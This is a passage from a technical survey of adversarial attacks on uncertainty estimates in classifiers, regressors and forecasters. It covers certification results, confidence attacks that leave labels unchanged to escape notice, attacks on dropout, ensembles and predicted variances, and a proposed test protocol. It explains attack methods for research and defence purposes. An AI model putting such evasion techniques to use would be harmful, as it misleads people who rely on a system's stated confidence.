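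DDNet and PriorNet failed on the tables of measurements even without an attack. On the image patches, where sky was the unfamiliar class, DDNet gave sky higher uncertainty than the familiar classes in only 4.1% of comparisons. PriorNet did so in 17.1%, although it had trained on a different unfamiliar class. Neither network's training had required high uncertainty on sky. PostNet, which estimates density, gave sky the higher uncertainty in 99.2% of comparisons.

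PostNet's scores under large attacks overstate its robustness. On the motor measurements, PGD attacks on the unfamiliar inputs reduced its score to 27.3 at radius 0.5, but the score was 86.7 at radius 2 and 99.5 at radius 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that density estimation may explain the higher scores. But an attacker allowed a larger radius can still make any of the smaller changes, so the worst-case score cannot rise with the radius. PGD therefore failed at the larger radii to find changes that it had found at a smaller one.

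Malinin and Gales had earlier reported a more encouraging result for prior networks, in which an attacker needed more computation to change the prediction and evade detection at the same time. They used their own form of adversarial training, which the PriorNet in these tests did not have, so the two results are compatible.

### Robust training and certification

In the first version of the study, Kopetzki and colleagues tried to make the networks more robust by also training them on inputs altered by prediction attacks, uncertainty attacks or random noise. They evaluated the result with randomised smoothing as well as attacks. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input and can certify that no change to the input up to a certain size would alter the outcome. Here, each copy was classed as "familiar" or "unfamiliar" depending on whether the differential entropy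 was above a threshold chosen on held-out data.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly certified as familiar, followed by the percentage of house numbers correctly certified as unfamiliar, with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

| Added to the training data | PostNet | PriorNet | DDNet | EvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 / 99 | 83 / 4 | 64 / 28 | 53 / 55 |
| Prediction attacks | 22 / 99 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 45 | 29 / 97 |
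| Uncertainty attacks | 30 / 95 | 1 / 99 | 37 / 82 | 39 / 78 |
| Random noise | 63 / 93 | 2 / 98 | 69 / 86 | 59 / 93 |

A detector that calls every image familiar would score 100 / 0, and it would be useless even though no attack could change its verdict. Certified verdicts are better than this only if the two percentages add up to more than 100, and PriorNet's never exceeded 100 by more than a fraction of a point. For the other networks, training on attacks mostly raised one percentage and lowered the other. EvNet, for example, certified many more house numbers but far fewer familiar photographs. Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that robust training helped on familiar or unfamiliar inputs, but that high robustness on both was hard to achieve.

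Training on random noise came closest to helping on both familiar photographs and house numbers. DDNet and EvNet improved on both, while PostNet gained 40 points on the photographs but lost 6 on the house numbers. These networks had an advantage because smoothing also adds noise to every input, and they had already been trained on such inputs. A trade-off remained at higher noise levels.

A certificate can also guarantee that a wrong answer will stay wrong under small changes to the input. Without robust training, PostNet wrongly certified 75% of the CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar. Kopetzki and colleagues call such cases worse than adversarial examples. With noise of 0.2, training PostNet on uncertainty attacks raised the share of wrongly certified photographs from 73.5% to 93.5%.

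The final version of Kopetzki and colleagues' paper replaced the yes-or-no answer with median smoothing, which takes the median differential entropy over the noisy copies and guarantees limits on how much it can change. They write in the abstract that this "significantly increases robustness", while adversarial training has a minor effect. When they attacked the CIFAR-10 photographs at radius 0.2, the smoothed PostNet distinguished them from house numbers with a precision-recall score of 65.6, compared with 47.2 for the ordinary PostNet.

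Most of that improvement probably comes from a change in the test set. The smoothed networks were tested on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so a random ranking would score 50. The ordinary networks' lowest scores were 15.4, which is the lowest possible score when about 28% of the images count as positive cases, so a random ranking would score about 28. The smoothed network was therefore 16 points above chance and the ordinary one 19. Smoothing did help at radius 0.5, where it turned a misleading ranking into one no better than random, with a score of 50.6.

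The guarantees were also weak. At radius 0.1, the smoothed PostNet's score could lie anywhere between 35.0 and 97.4. At radius 0.5, the range was 30.7 to 100, which covers every possible score on that test set. Charpentier later described the gains from both smoothing and adversarial training as small and called adversarial robustness for uncertainty estimation "still unsolved".

### Leaving every predicted label unchanged

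An attack that lowers accuracy may alert someone who monitors it. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed one that doesn't. For each image, it computes how every pixel affects the network's confidence in its predicted label. Then it takes one step:

- If the prediction is correct, the step lowers the confidence.
- If the prediction is wrong, the step raises the confidence.
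- If the step would change the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.

An attack can leave a classifier's labels and accuracy unchanged while making its mistakes look more reliable than its correct answers. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. Such an attack could make the model most confident of repayment by people who will default.

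The attack was tested on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The measure of damage was the error rate among the most confident predictions, averaged over every possible share of accepted predictions. If confidence were random, this average would equal the network's overall error rate. The table shows the results, in percent, when the attacker couldn't see inside the target network and computed the changes on an ensemble of ResNet50 networks instead.

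| Largest change per value | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet50 | Ensemble of five ResNet50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.0005 | 7.9 | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.005 | 18.5 | 43.7 | 27.9 |
| 0.05 | 30.1 | 45.7 | 38.1 |
| Random confidence | 22.3 | 24.0 | 22.4 |

With changes limited to 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness steps, the confidence of ResNet50 and of the ensemble was worse than random. The attack worked less well on EfficientNet, whose design differs from the networks used to compute the changes. When Galil and El-Yaniv used EfficientNet's own gradients with the same limit, almost all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong. Only 22.3% of its predictions were wrong overall, so the attack had moved nearly all the mistakes to the top of the confidence ranking. The smallest limit, 0.0005, is about an eighth of a brightness step, so saving the image in an ordinary format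 would erase the change.

Dropout sampling offered only slightly more protection. With larger attack budgets, attacking the confidence of the ordinary network, with dropout switched off, did more damage than attacking the dropout uncertainty itself. An attacker may therefore not need to know how a system computes its uncertainty.

The target most relevant to variance networks is SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate trained output that determines which predictions to accept. Galil and El-Yaniv tested a version that accepted 64.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs, with an error rate of 0.12% on those it accepted. Attacking the separate output with a limit of 0.005 raised this error rate to 7.47%, and attacking the class confidence raised it to 7.96%. The network misclassified 5.17% of all the photographs. Accepting all of these mistakes would have made the error rate among accepted photographs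 5.17/64.8, or 7.98%, so the second attack got practically every mistake accepted.

The attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong, and this limits large-scale use of the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv note that a second accurate model could supply the likely answers. Or an attacker might only want high confidence for one answer, such as "approve the loan", whether or not it is correct. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration* (2024) also demonstrates attacks that can go unnoticed and that severely damage a classifier's calibration.

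### Attacks on dropout and ensembles

Ledda and colleagues removed the need for true answers by lowering the uncertainty on every image. Their 2023 study tests only overconfidence attacks. On CIFAR-10, they allowed each value to change by between 1 and 8 brightness steps and ran PGD for 150 iterations against dropout networks and ensembles of five. They compared three ways of lowering the uncertainty:

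- The minimum variance attack reduces the variance among the sampled predictions directly.
- The auto-target attack pushes all the predictions towards the most likely wrong class.
- The stabilising attack pushes them towards whichever class is already most likely.

The stabilising attack worked best overall. It made the predictions agree and increased the confidence of each one, which lowered both variance and entropy. Neither this attack nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy.

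The auto-target attack helps explain why uncertainty seems to detect some prediction attacks. As the attack pushes an image towards a wrong class, the variance first rises, because the sampled predictions differ near the boundary between classes. The variance falls once most of them have crossed the boundary. An attacker therefore gets a confident error only by continuing past the first wrong prediction, where the variance is still high. This fits the earlier results in which uncertainty detected one-step attacks but not longer ones.

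Ledda and colleagues then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images removed many of the unfamiliar ones. As the attack on the unfamiliar images grew stronger, this rule began to remove familiar images first. With a budget of 8 steps, the stabilising attack completely defeated the ensemble and a version of dropout added after training. Networks trained with dropout resisted the attack better.

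Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find ensembles the least robust. After 8 steps of the attack, the variance among an ensemble's members fell to around 0.000001, compared with 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout, although both had started at similar levels. Dropout may keep some variance under attack because it switches off different units on every pass, while the five members of an ensemble are fixed and an attacker can fit the change to all of them. Galil and El-Yaniv found that even their smallest ensemble was more resilient than a single network, and that larger ones were more resilient still. They compared ensembles with single networks rather than with dropout, and measured how well confidence ranked predictions after a single step rather than how small the variance became after many. Ledda and colleagues also expect larger ensembles to be more robust.

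They also tested a single-pass method that measures uncertainty as the distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre. An attacker can lower this uncertainty by moving the features towards a centre, and choosing the centre of a wrong class also changes the prediction. Small changes to the images made the uncertainty unreliable on unfamiliar images, but larger changes did not reduce accuracy on the mixed images to zero.

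In image segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and its uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects. With a budget of 2 steps, the minimum variance attack lowered uncertainty across two example images but had less effect at the edges. An attack that pushed every pixel towards "background" lowered uncertainty everywhere, because a segmentation with only one class has no edges. Ledda and colleagues have since studied adversarial training as a defence against uncertainty attacks.

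### What carries over to a predicted variance

An attacker can apply the same basic method to a predicted variance by following its gradient. In an evidential regression network, an attacker could lower the epistemic uncertainty by raising ν, the count of imaginary observations, without changing the prediction γ.

Keeping the prediction fixed may weaken an attack on the variance only slightly. In the earlier network with two inputs, the gradient of the mean is (3, −1) and the gradient of the log variance is (0.5, 2). If each input can change by at most 0.1, the strongest attack on the variance changes the inputs by (−0.1, −0.1), which reduces the variance by 22% and the mean by 0.2. The change (−0.033, −0.1) still reduces the variance by 19% but leaves the mean almost unchanged, because 3 × (−0.033) + 0.1 is about zero. An image has thousands of inputs, so an attacker has many more ways to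 change the variance without changing the mean.

The size of the effect does not carry over from classifiers to variance networks. A classifier's confidence depends on the same probabilities as its label, which limits some attacks. With two classes, for example, confidence in the predicted class cannot fall below 50% without changing the label. A variance network outputs its variance separately, so it has no such limit. It also has no boundary between classes, so the rise and fall that Ledda and colleagues saw under the auto-target attack need not occur.

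In regression the damage takes a different form, because the variance sets the width of an interval. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and a network's 90% intervals are correct. If an attack divides every variance by 4 without moving the means, the intervals become half as wide and cover only 59% of the true values. If it divides them by 16, coverage falls to 32%. Neither attack changes how the predictions rank by variance, so a test of that ranking would miss both.

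An attacker needs some knowledge of which predictions are wrong to damage the ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attack on regression could treat any prediction with an above-median loss as wrong, then lower the variance of those predictions and raise it for the rest. They meant the variance among several outputs, such as those of an ensemble, but the same rule would work for a predicted variance.

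Making the members of a variance network ensemble predict the same mean removes only part of the ensemble's uncertainty. In the earlier example with two members, an attack like the minimum variance attack could reduce the combined variance from 5 to 1 by bringing the means together. To get below 1, the attacker would also have to lower the predicted variances.

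## Attacks aimed at the variance in regression and forecasting

The gradient an attacker follows to change a predicted variance also gives a first estimate of how much a small input change can alter that variance.

### How far a small change can move the variance

Let s(x) be the log of the predicted variance, and suppose the attacker can change each input value by at most ε. If input i changes by δᵢ, then for small changes

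s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ.

The one-step overconfidence attack sets δᵢ = −ε · sign(∂s/∂xᵢ), which lowers s by

ε Σᵢ |∂s/∂xᵢ|,

and the opposite changes raise s by the same amount. As in an attack on the prediction, many tiny effects add up.

In an invented example, a photograph has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the average absolute gradient of s is 0.05, and ε is 0.01. The attack can move the log-variance by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 5, which multiplies or divides the variance by about 148.

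| | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | ±16.4 |
| Log-variance lowered by 5 | 0.82 | ±1.35 |
| Log-variance raised by 5 | 122 | ±200 |

If the errors are Gaussian with an actual standard deviation of 10, the narrow interval contains only about 11% of the true values.

Random noise of the same size changes the variance far less, because most of the terms cancel when each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random. With equal gradients, the log-variance typically changes by 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of the attack's effect, so the standard deviation changes by only about 2.5%. A network can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

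Rescaling the variance using held-out data doesn't prevent the attack either. Multiplying every variance by a constant adds a constant to s and leaves its gradient unchanged, so the same attack still reduces the variance by a factor of 148.

### Keeping the prediction fixed

In the earlier network with two inputs, holding the mean fixed cost the attacker little. In general, to first order, it adds the condition Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂μ/∂xᵢ = 0. The most the attacker can then move s is the smallest value, over all numbers λ, of

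ε Σᵢ |∂s/∂xᵢ − λ · ∂μ/∂xᵢ|.

Keeping the mean fixed therefore weakens the attack on the variance only to the extent that the two gradients overlap. In the photograph, suppose the gradient of s has the same size at every pixel, and so does the gradient of the mean. The two gradients have the same sign at 5,100 pixels and opposite signs at 4,900. The attack on the variance then also moves the mean, because the changes from 200 pixels do not cancel. If the attacker leaves 200 of the 5,100 pixels unchanged, the mean stays the same and the log-variance moves by 4.9 instead of 5.

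The attack fails if the two gradients are proportional. This happens when the variance depends on the input only through the mean, for example in a network whose predicted standard deviation is always 10% of its predicted mean. Such a network gives the same variance for any two inputs with the same predicted mean, which defeats much of the purpose of having a variance output.

### When the linear estimate fails

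The estimate uses the gradient at the original input, but the gradient changes as the input moves. In a ReLU network whose variance output uses an exponential, the formula for s is exact only until some unit switches on or off. The estimate clearly fails for large changes to the input, since with ε = 1 it would predict a change of 500 in the log-variance for the photograph.

Multiplying ε by the gradient sum at the original input can overestimate how far an attack can move s, because the gradients shrink or change sign as the input changes, because some pixels are already at 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction, or because the software sets a minimum variance. It can also underestimate the change. If s is flat at the original input but steep nearby, the gradient is close to zero and a one-step attack finds nothing, while an attack with many steps from a random starting point might succeed.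 The true limit is at most ε times the largest gradient sum anywhere within the budget, which is much harder to calculate than the sum at one point.

The example therefore shows that a small average gradient is enough for a large effect, but experiments are needed to show whether real networks have such gradients.

### Attacks on Bayesian regression

The closest experiments in regression use Bayesian models, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of their parameters. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, designed two kinds of attack on the resulting predictive distribution:

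- A point attack chooses a statistic of the outcome, such as its mean or the profit it would bring, and moves the expected value of that statistic towards a target.
- A distribution attack chooses a whole target distribution and makes the predicted one as similar to it as possible. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

Both attacks estimate their gradients from random draws, so they work even on models whose predictive distribution has no formula.

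The simplest test used linear regression with two inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and noise with a known variance of 1. The predicted variance at an input x is

1 + xᵀΛ⁻¹x,

where Λ grows with the number of training points. The 1 is the noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The other term is the epistemic uncertainty about the two coefficients, and it grows as x moves away from the centre of the data.

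Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple this variance without changing the mean. They argue that such an attack is unlikely to work with 1,000 data points, because nearly all the uncertainty is then aleatoric, and changing the inputs cannot affect aleatoric uncertainty. The formula supports this argument, since quadrupling the variance would require moving an input about 46 units from the centre of the data if the model was trained on 700 of those points, but only about 6 units if it was trained on ten. When they attacked a model trained on so little data, their attack moved most inputs away from the training points to where the variance was higher, but a change of length 1 still did not reach the target.

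When the two inputs were almost perfectly correlated, however, a change of length 2 did raise the variance of a model built from 1,000 points, though it also moved the mean. The same attack failed when the inputs were uncorrelated. Correlated inputs leave some combinations of values rare however much data the model has, so its predictions for those combinations remain uncertain.

An attacker cannot change the aleatoric uncertainty in this linear model because its noise variance is the same for every input. In a variance network, the noise variance is a learned function of the input, so an attacker can change it by moving the input in any direction where its gradient is not zero. This difference matters most when the attacker wants false confidence. In the linear model, no input can bring the total variance below 1, and with plenty of data it is already close to 1. A variance network has no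 such floor unless its designer adds one, and more training data does not make its noise variance depend less on the input.

### Results on real data and a small neural network

Arce and colleagues then attacked linear models of wine quality, buildings' heating needs and California house prices. In the point attack, they tried to move each prediction to twice the average value in the training data. In the distribution attack, they aimed for twice the original mean and four times the original variance. The table shows how far the predictions remained from these targets when the attacker could change the inputs by a total Euclidean length of 0, 0.2 or 0.5.

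| Dataset | Distance of mean from target (0 / 0.2 / 0.5) | KL divergence from target distribution (0 / 0.2 / 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 / 4.07 / 1.39 | 20.0 / 11.3 / 8.4 |
| Heating | 5.96 / 4.94 / 3.52 | 31.5 / 24.4 / 15.8 |
| Housing | 2.27 / 0.36 / 0.025 | 4.00 / 0.82 / 0.89 |

The attacks on the mean worked. On the housing data, the smaller change moved the predicted mean 84% of the way to the target and raised the typical error against the true prices from 0.80 to 2.31.

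A change in the mean alone could explain the falling KL divergence, which Arce and colleagues also read as evidence that the attack manipulates uncertainty. If the attack moved the mean exactly to its target and left the variance at a quarter of the target variance, the KL divergence between the two Gaussians would be ½ ln(¼) + 4/2 − ½ = 0.81. The attack on the housing model reached 0.82 and got no lower with the larger budget. So the variance may hardly have changed, as one would expect of a linear model with thousands of training points.

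A Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of three units, trained to predict wine quality from 11 measurements, gave clearer evidence. The attack used input changes of length 0.7 and raised both the predicted mean and the variance. The predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. The noise variance did not depend on the input here either, so the rise in variance must have come from greater disagreement among the plausible networks.

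In another test, a winery reports false measurements to a rating agency to inflate the expected profit from a wine. The true measurements gave an expected profit of about 1.4, and changes of length 0.5 were enough to raise it to the target of 3. The attack worked almost as well when the winery did not know the design of the agency's network. With only a third of the training data, the winery missed the target by 0.73. When it knew only the seven least informative measurements, it missed by 1.36, not much better than the original gap of 1.6.

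Attacks on the variance alone depended more on what the attacker knew about the model. In the linear model with two inputs, an attacker who had different training data and assumed a different prior could not raise the variance at any attack strength.

All the attacks on uncertainty in these regression experiments were designed to raise the variance. An attacker who wanted someone to trust a bad prediction would instead try to lower it. Arce and colleagues tried both on a classifier and found it harder to lower the uncertainty than to raise it.

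### Forecasters that output distributions

Some forecasting models contain an ordinary variance network. DeepAR, a forecaster in Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, takes a series of past values and outputs a distribution for the next one, often as a mean and a standard deviation. It draws a random value from this distribution, treats it as the next observation, and repeats the process until it has a complete possible future. It generates many futures this way, and together they make up the forecast.

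Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attacked a DeepAR model of electricity use and a similar model they trained on share prices. The share-price model computes its standard deviation with an exponential function and is trained by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, so at each step it is an ordinary variance network.

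The attacker chooses a statistic of the future, such as the return on a share over ten days, and changes the past values to move its expected value towards a target. The difficulty is to find the gradient when the forecast consists of random draws. The best solution was to write each draw as

y = μ + ησ,

where η is a random number from a standard Gaussian distribution. With η fixed, y is a smooth function of the past values, and the attacker can follow its gradient through both μ and σ.

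For share prices, Dang-Nhu and colleagues measured the size of an attack by the square root of the sum of the squared relative changes. A size of 0.016 allows a change of 1.6% to one price or 0.16% to each of 100 prices. They tested a strategy that buys the ten shares with the highest predicted returns and sells the ten with the lowest. The strategy gained about 0.96% over ten days without an attack, but an attack of size 0.016 turned the gain into a loss. However, this attack used the true future returns to decide which way to push each forecast, and a real market manipulator would not know them.

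Dang-Nhu and colleagues also classified each share as "buy", "sell" or "uncertain", and attacks of size 0.1 produced the intended classification in about 80% of cases. The "uncertain" label depended on how precisely the average return could be estimated from 10,000 randomly drawn futures, and had little to do with the predicted variance. Drawing more futures would make the label rarer even if the forecast stayed equally uncertain.

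The electricity model used a week of hourly readings to forecast the next day. With a budget of 1.0, the attack made the forecast for the 18th hour at least 20% too low in 70% of cases. With a budget of 0.8, the typical forecast was 20% too low when the attacker pushed it down and 15% too high when pushed up.

These attacks targeted expected values, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues did not report how they affected the width or coverage of the forecast intervals. With a small change, the method could target the variance. The variance of y is the expected value of y² minus the square of the expected value of y, so an attacker could set targets for the expected values of y and y². For example, a forecast with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 has an expected y² of 10,400. Meeting targets of 100 for y and 10,025 for y² would keep the mean and reduce the standard deviation to 5.

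Option pricing is a practical reason to attack the predicted variance. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and its value depends on how widely the future share price could vary. If the predicted distribution is Gaussian and its mean equals the fixed price, the expected payoff is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation would therefore halve the expected payoff without changing the predicted share price. Dang-Nhu and colleagues used their model to predict option payoffs but did not attack those predictions.

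Later work on forecasters has also concentrated on the predicted values. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack on DeepAR with several datasets and tested smoothing as a defence. They define robustness by the average difference between the quantiles of the original and attacked forecasts, so a change in standard deviation from 20 to 5 would count as a difference of about 12 even if the mean stayed the same. However, their experiments measured only the error of the point forecasts.

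*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacked six large models that can forecast new kinds of data without further training. Some of these models output distributions, but the attacks tried to make the forecast wrong or to give it a chosen shape, such as a reversed trend. *INTARG* (2026) uses the width of a predicted interval to choose when to attack a forecasting model, but does not try to change the width.

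An attack can also target the decision based on a forecast. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) considers a supermarket that uses a statistical model, not a neural network, to decide how much of a product to stock for a weekend. An attacker reduced the best order from 136 units to 116 by falsifying sales figures over three weekends, lowering them gradually so that an automatic check on the model's accuracy would not raise an alarm. An attack that made the smallest possible total change to the figures produced the same order but would have triggered the check.

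The best order size depends on both the average and the spread of possible sales. If running out costs more than having stock left over, the supermarket should order more when sales are harder to predict. An attacker could therefore reduce the order by lowering only the predicted variance.

### The missing test of ordinary variance networks

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published attack on the variance output of an ordinary variance network in depth estimation, object detection, trajectory prediction or forecasting.

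Attacks on regression and forecasting networks have aimed at the predictions rather than the variance, though plenty of networks output a variance that could be attacked. *Gaussian YOLOv3* (2019), an object detector for self-driving cars, predicts one for each of the four numbers that describe a box's position and size. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) shows how to make a network predict a depth map of the attacker's choice. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) alters the past movements of vehicles in physically realistic ways. This increased trajectory prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation it could make a self-driving car leave the road or hit another vehicle. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) adds attacks that hide a coming collision from the prediction model.

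Some related results suggest that an attack on the predicted variance would work. *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) examines how much a network's prediction would vary if it had learned from different samples of data. On simulated regression data, an attack could change this variation with little effect on the average prediction. This variation is closer to the disagreement within an ensemble than to a variance the network predicts.

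*Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes how a model's owner can add a penalty during training that makes the model report high uncertainty for inputs in a chosen range. The owner could then use that uncertainty as an excuse to refuse certain people a service. In a regression test with one input variable, the penalty pushed the predicted variance towards 4 for inputs between −3 and −2, where the true noise variance was at most about 0.11, and the predicted variance rose sharply in that range. A network can thus learn a variance unrelated to its errors, but the attack requires access to the training process.

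*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the most relevant coverage figures, from tests of quantile regression. The network took the starting positions of several simulated agents and predicted an interval for the total reward over five steps. A constant correction, fitted on held-out data, adjusted the intervals to a target coverage of 90%. FGSM then altered the test inputs. The table gives the coverage in percent, with the average interval width in brackets.

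| Simulated task | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal while avoiding an opponent | 87.1 (0.480) | 83.4 (0.484) | 74.5 (0.490) |
| Spread out over three landmarks | 86.4 (0.595) | 83.4 (0.602) | 76.8 (0.612) |
| Compete with an opponent for a landmark | 89.1 (0.643) | 87.5 (0.646) | 84.1 (0.652) |

The intervals widened by at most 3% from the smallest budget to the largest, while coverage fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. The intervals moved away from the true values, but their width changed too little to give much warning. This attack took only one step, and an attack designed to narrow the intervals could do more damage.

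### What a sound test would need

A test of a variance network should attack the variance in both directions. Three objectives would cover the main risks:

- Lower the variance while keeping the mean close to its original value.
- Raise the variance under the same condition.
- Maximise (y − μ(x′))²/σ²(x′), the squared error divided by the predicted variance at the altered input x′.

The last objective tests coverage directly, because a 90% interval misses the true value when this ratio exceeds 2.7. In the invented photograph, a prediction that is wrong by 5 has a ratio of 0.25 before the attack and 37 after it. Tests should also include an attack that changes the variance with no condition on the mean. Ledda and colleagues found that, for classifiers, attacks on the uncertainty alone changed it more effectively than attacks that also had to cause a wrong prediction.

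The attacker should know everything about the model, including its weights and any correction to its variance, and should be able to compute useful gradients. Some models have obscured gradients but are not robust. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that random sampling inside trajectory models obscures the gradient, and replaces the sampling with a fixed path during the attack. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in TimeMoE, a forecaster that sends its inputs through different parts of the network. On sales data, the gradient-based attack PGD increased its error by only 8% on average, while a method that tries small changes and keeps those that help the attack increased it by 71%. Tests should therefore include an attack that does not use gradients.

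Each attack also needs many steps and several random starting points. Dang-Nhu and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used 300 for PGD. The tester should keep adding steps and starting points until the results stop getting worse. If the results improve as the attack's budget grows, as PostNet's did under PGD, the attack is too weak. Even after a strong attack, the measured coverage is only an upper limit on worst-case coverage.

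The results should include coverage, ranking quality, average width and prediction error at every attack budget, starting from zero. Coverage alone would miss an attack that makes every interval ten times wider, since coverage would rise. Coverage should be measured against the true value for the original input, because the attack changes the input too little to alter the depth of a scene or the position of a car.

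Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation serves as a control. If noise reduces coverage as much as the attack does, the network is fragile in general. If noise has little effect but the attack has a large one, the network is weak in particular directions that ordinary testing would be very unlikely to find.

A second control would be the same network with constant-width intervals. An attack can move these intervals but cannot narrow them, so any loss of coverage must come from the mean. If the network loses more coverage with its learned variance than with constant-width intervals under the same attack, the learned variance has made the system easier to attack.

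## Studies in which the system's own search chooses the inputs

Engineers often use a network to search for good inputs. For example, they may score thousands of candidate materials and make the one with the highest predicted strength, or have a robot's planner compare many sequences of actions. The search tends to select inputs whose value the network overestimates, because they look better than they are. This can happen even when no attacker has a reason or a way to tamper with the inputs.

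### Why a search finds the network's errors

A common precaution is to score each candidate by its predicted value minus a multiple of its predicted standard deviation. The table shows three invented candidates, scored with a multiple of 2.

| Candidate | True value | Predicted value | Predicted standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 11 |

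Without the penalty, the search would select B, whose prediction is 9 too high. The penalty rules out B because B's predicted standard deviation is large, but the search then selects C instead of A. C's prediction is 8 too high, or 16 times its predicted standard deviation. The penalised search therefore favours inputs whose value is overestimated and whose variance is underestimated. If one candidate in 10,000 were like C and the rest like A, a test on random candidates would find almost perfect coverage, but a search through all of them would select one like C.

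Even a correct variance can be misleading for an input chosen by search. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true value of 0, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, which it reports correctly. The highest of the 100 predictions is about 2.5 on average, and its 90% interval contains the true value less than 1% of the time. With 10,000 candidates, the highest prediction averages about 3.9. Statisticians call this effect the optimiser's curse. The penalty does not change which candidate is chosen here, because it is the same for all of them.

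Unlike an attacker, who usually has to keep the change to an input small, a search may go far from the training data, where the loss does not determine the variance. But a search finds only the errors that raise the score, whereas an attacker looks for any harmful error. The number of errors found also depends on how thorough the search is. Ten ordinary candidates will rarely include one like C, but an optimiser that follows the network's gradients can search for one directly.

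Any uncertainty estimate computed by a network has this problem to some degree, because the estimate is also a function of the input, and the search can find inputs that make it wrong. The problem should be worst when one output serves as both the value and the confidence, as with a classifier's probability, since an input that raises one also raises the other. A variance network has separate outputs for the two, so the search has to find an input that makes both wrong. With an ensemble, it has to find an input on which several networks make the same mistake. Designers can also avoid open-ended search by generating candidates that resemble known good examples, though this limits how far the system can improve on those examples.

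A direct test would run the penalised search with increasing effort and measure the error on each selected input as a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. It would compare these errors with those on random candidates. People would also judge whether the selected inputs look natural. Studies of atomic simulations, planning and language-model training each cover part of this test.

### Simulations that move into unfamiliar structures

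Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, because exact quantum calculations are slow. A simulation then moves the atoms according to the predicted forces, which push them towards lower predicted energy. If the network wrongly predicts a low energy for an impossible structure, the atoms can move into it and ruin the simulation. The simulation therefore selects the network's inputs, even without an explicit goal.

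Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, compared four estimates of the uncertainty in the forces. They came from a variance network, an evidential network, an ensemble of ordinary networks, and a density score based on a network's features. The three datasets differed in how far the test structures lay from the training data:

- Ten small organic molecules, with training and test structures from the same simulations.
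- Ammonia, with 78 training structures of low energy and 200 test structures whose energies ranged up to 20 times higher.
- Silica glass, with 1,590 training structures and 402 test structures that included much higher energies and forces.

The researchers measured ranking quality by the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which is 1 when both put the structures in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also measured how often a structure with a large error had a higher uncertainty than one with a small error. The table gives the second measure for the organic molecules, where errors above the median count as large and chance is 50%. The last column gives the share of ammonia simulations that remained physically possible when each method's network supplied the forces.

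| Method | Organic molecules: larger error has higher uncertainty | Ammonia: stable simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 79% | 50% |
| Variance network | 84% | 25% |
| Evidential network | 86% | 42% |
| Density score | 75% | 33% |

On the organic molecules, the variance network ranked errors well, although its force predictions were the least accurate of the four. On ammonia, its uncertainty estimates were the worst on every measure, including rank correlation, while the ensemble and the density score did best. On silica, all four methods ranked errors fairly well, and the best method depended on the measure. Tan and colleagues conclude that variance networks are good at identifying large errors within the training domain but less able to assign high uncertainty to structures that are poorly represented in the training data.

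The quantum calculations have no random noise, so the variance these networks predict must reflect misfit, as it did on the noiseless curve that Abbas and colleagues used.

Tan and colleagues also used adversarial sampling, in which a search alters known structures to find new ones for the training set. It moves the atoms in small steps to increase

p(x) · U(x),

where U is the uncertainty and p is the probability of the structure at a chosen temperature, calculated from its predicted energy. The probability term discourages structures that would almost never occur. The researchers then calculated the true energies and forces of the structures they found and retrained the networks. The ammonia and silica test structures came from earlier runs of the same kind of search, on models outside the comparison.

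This search looks for structures with high uncertainty, so it tests whether the uncertainty leads to useful new data. It does not test for the most dangerous failure, a large error with a small variance, because it gives structures with a small variance a low score and skips them. A design search, which subtracts the uncertainty, would favour structures with this failure.

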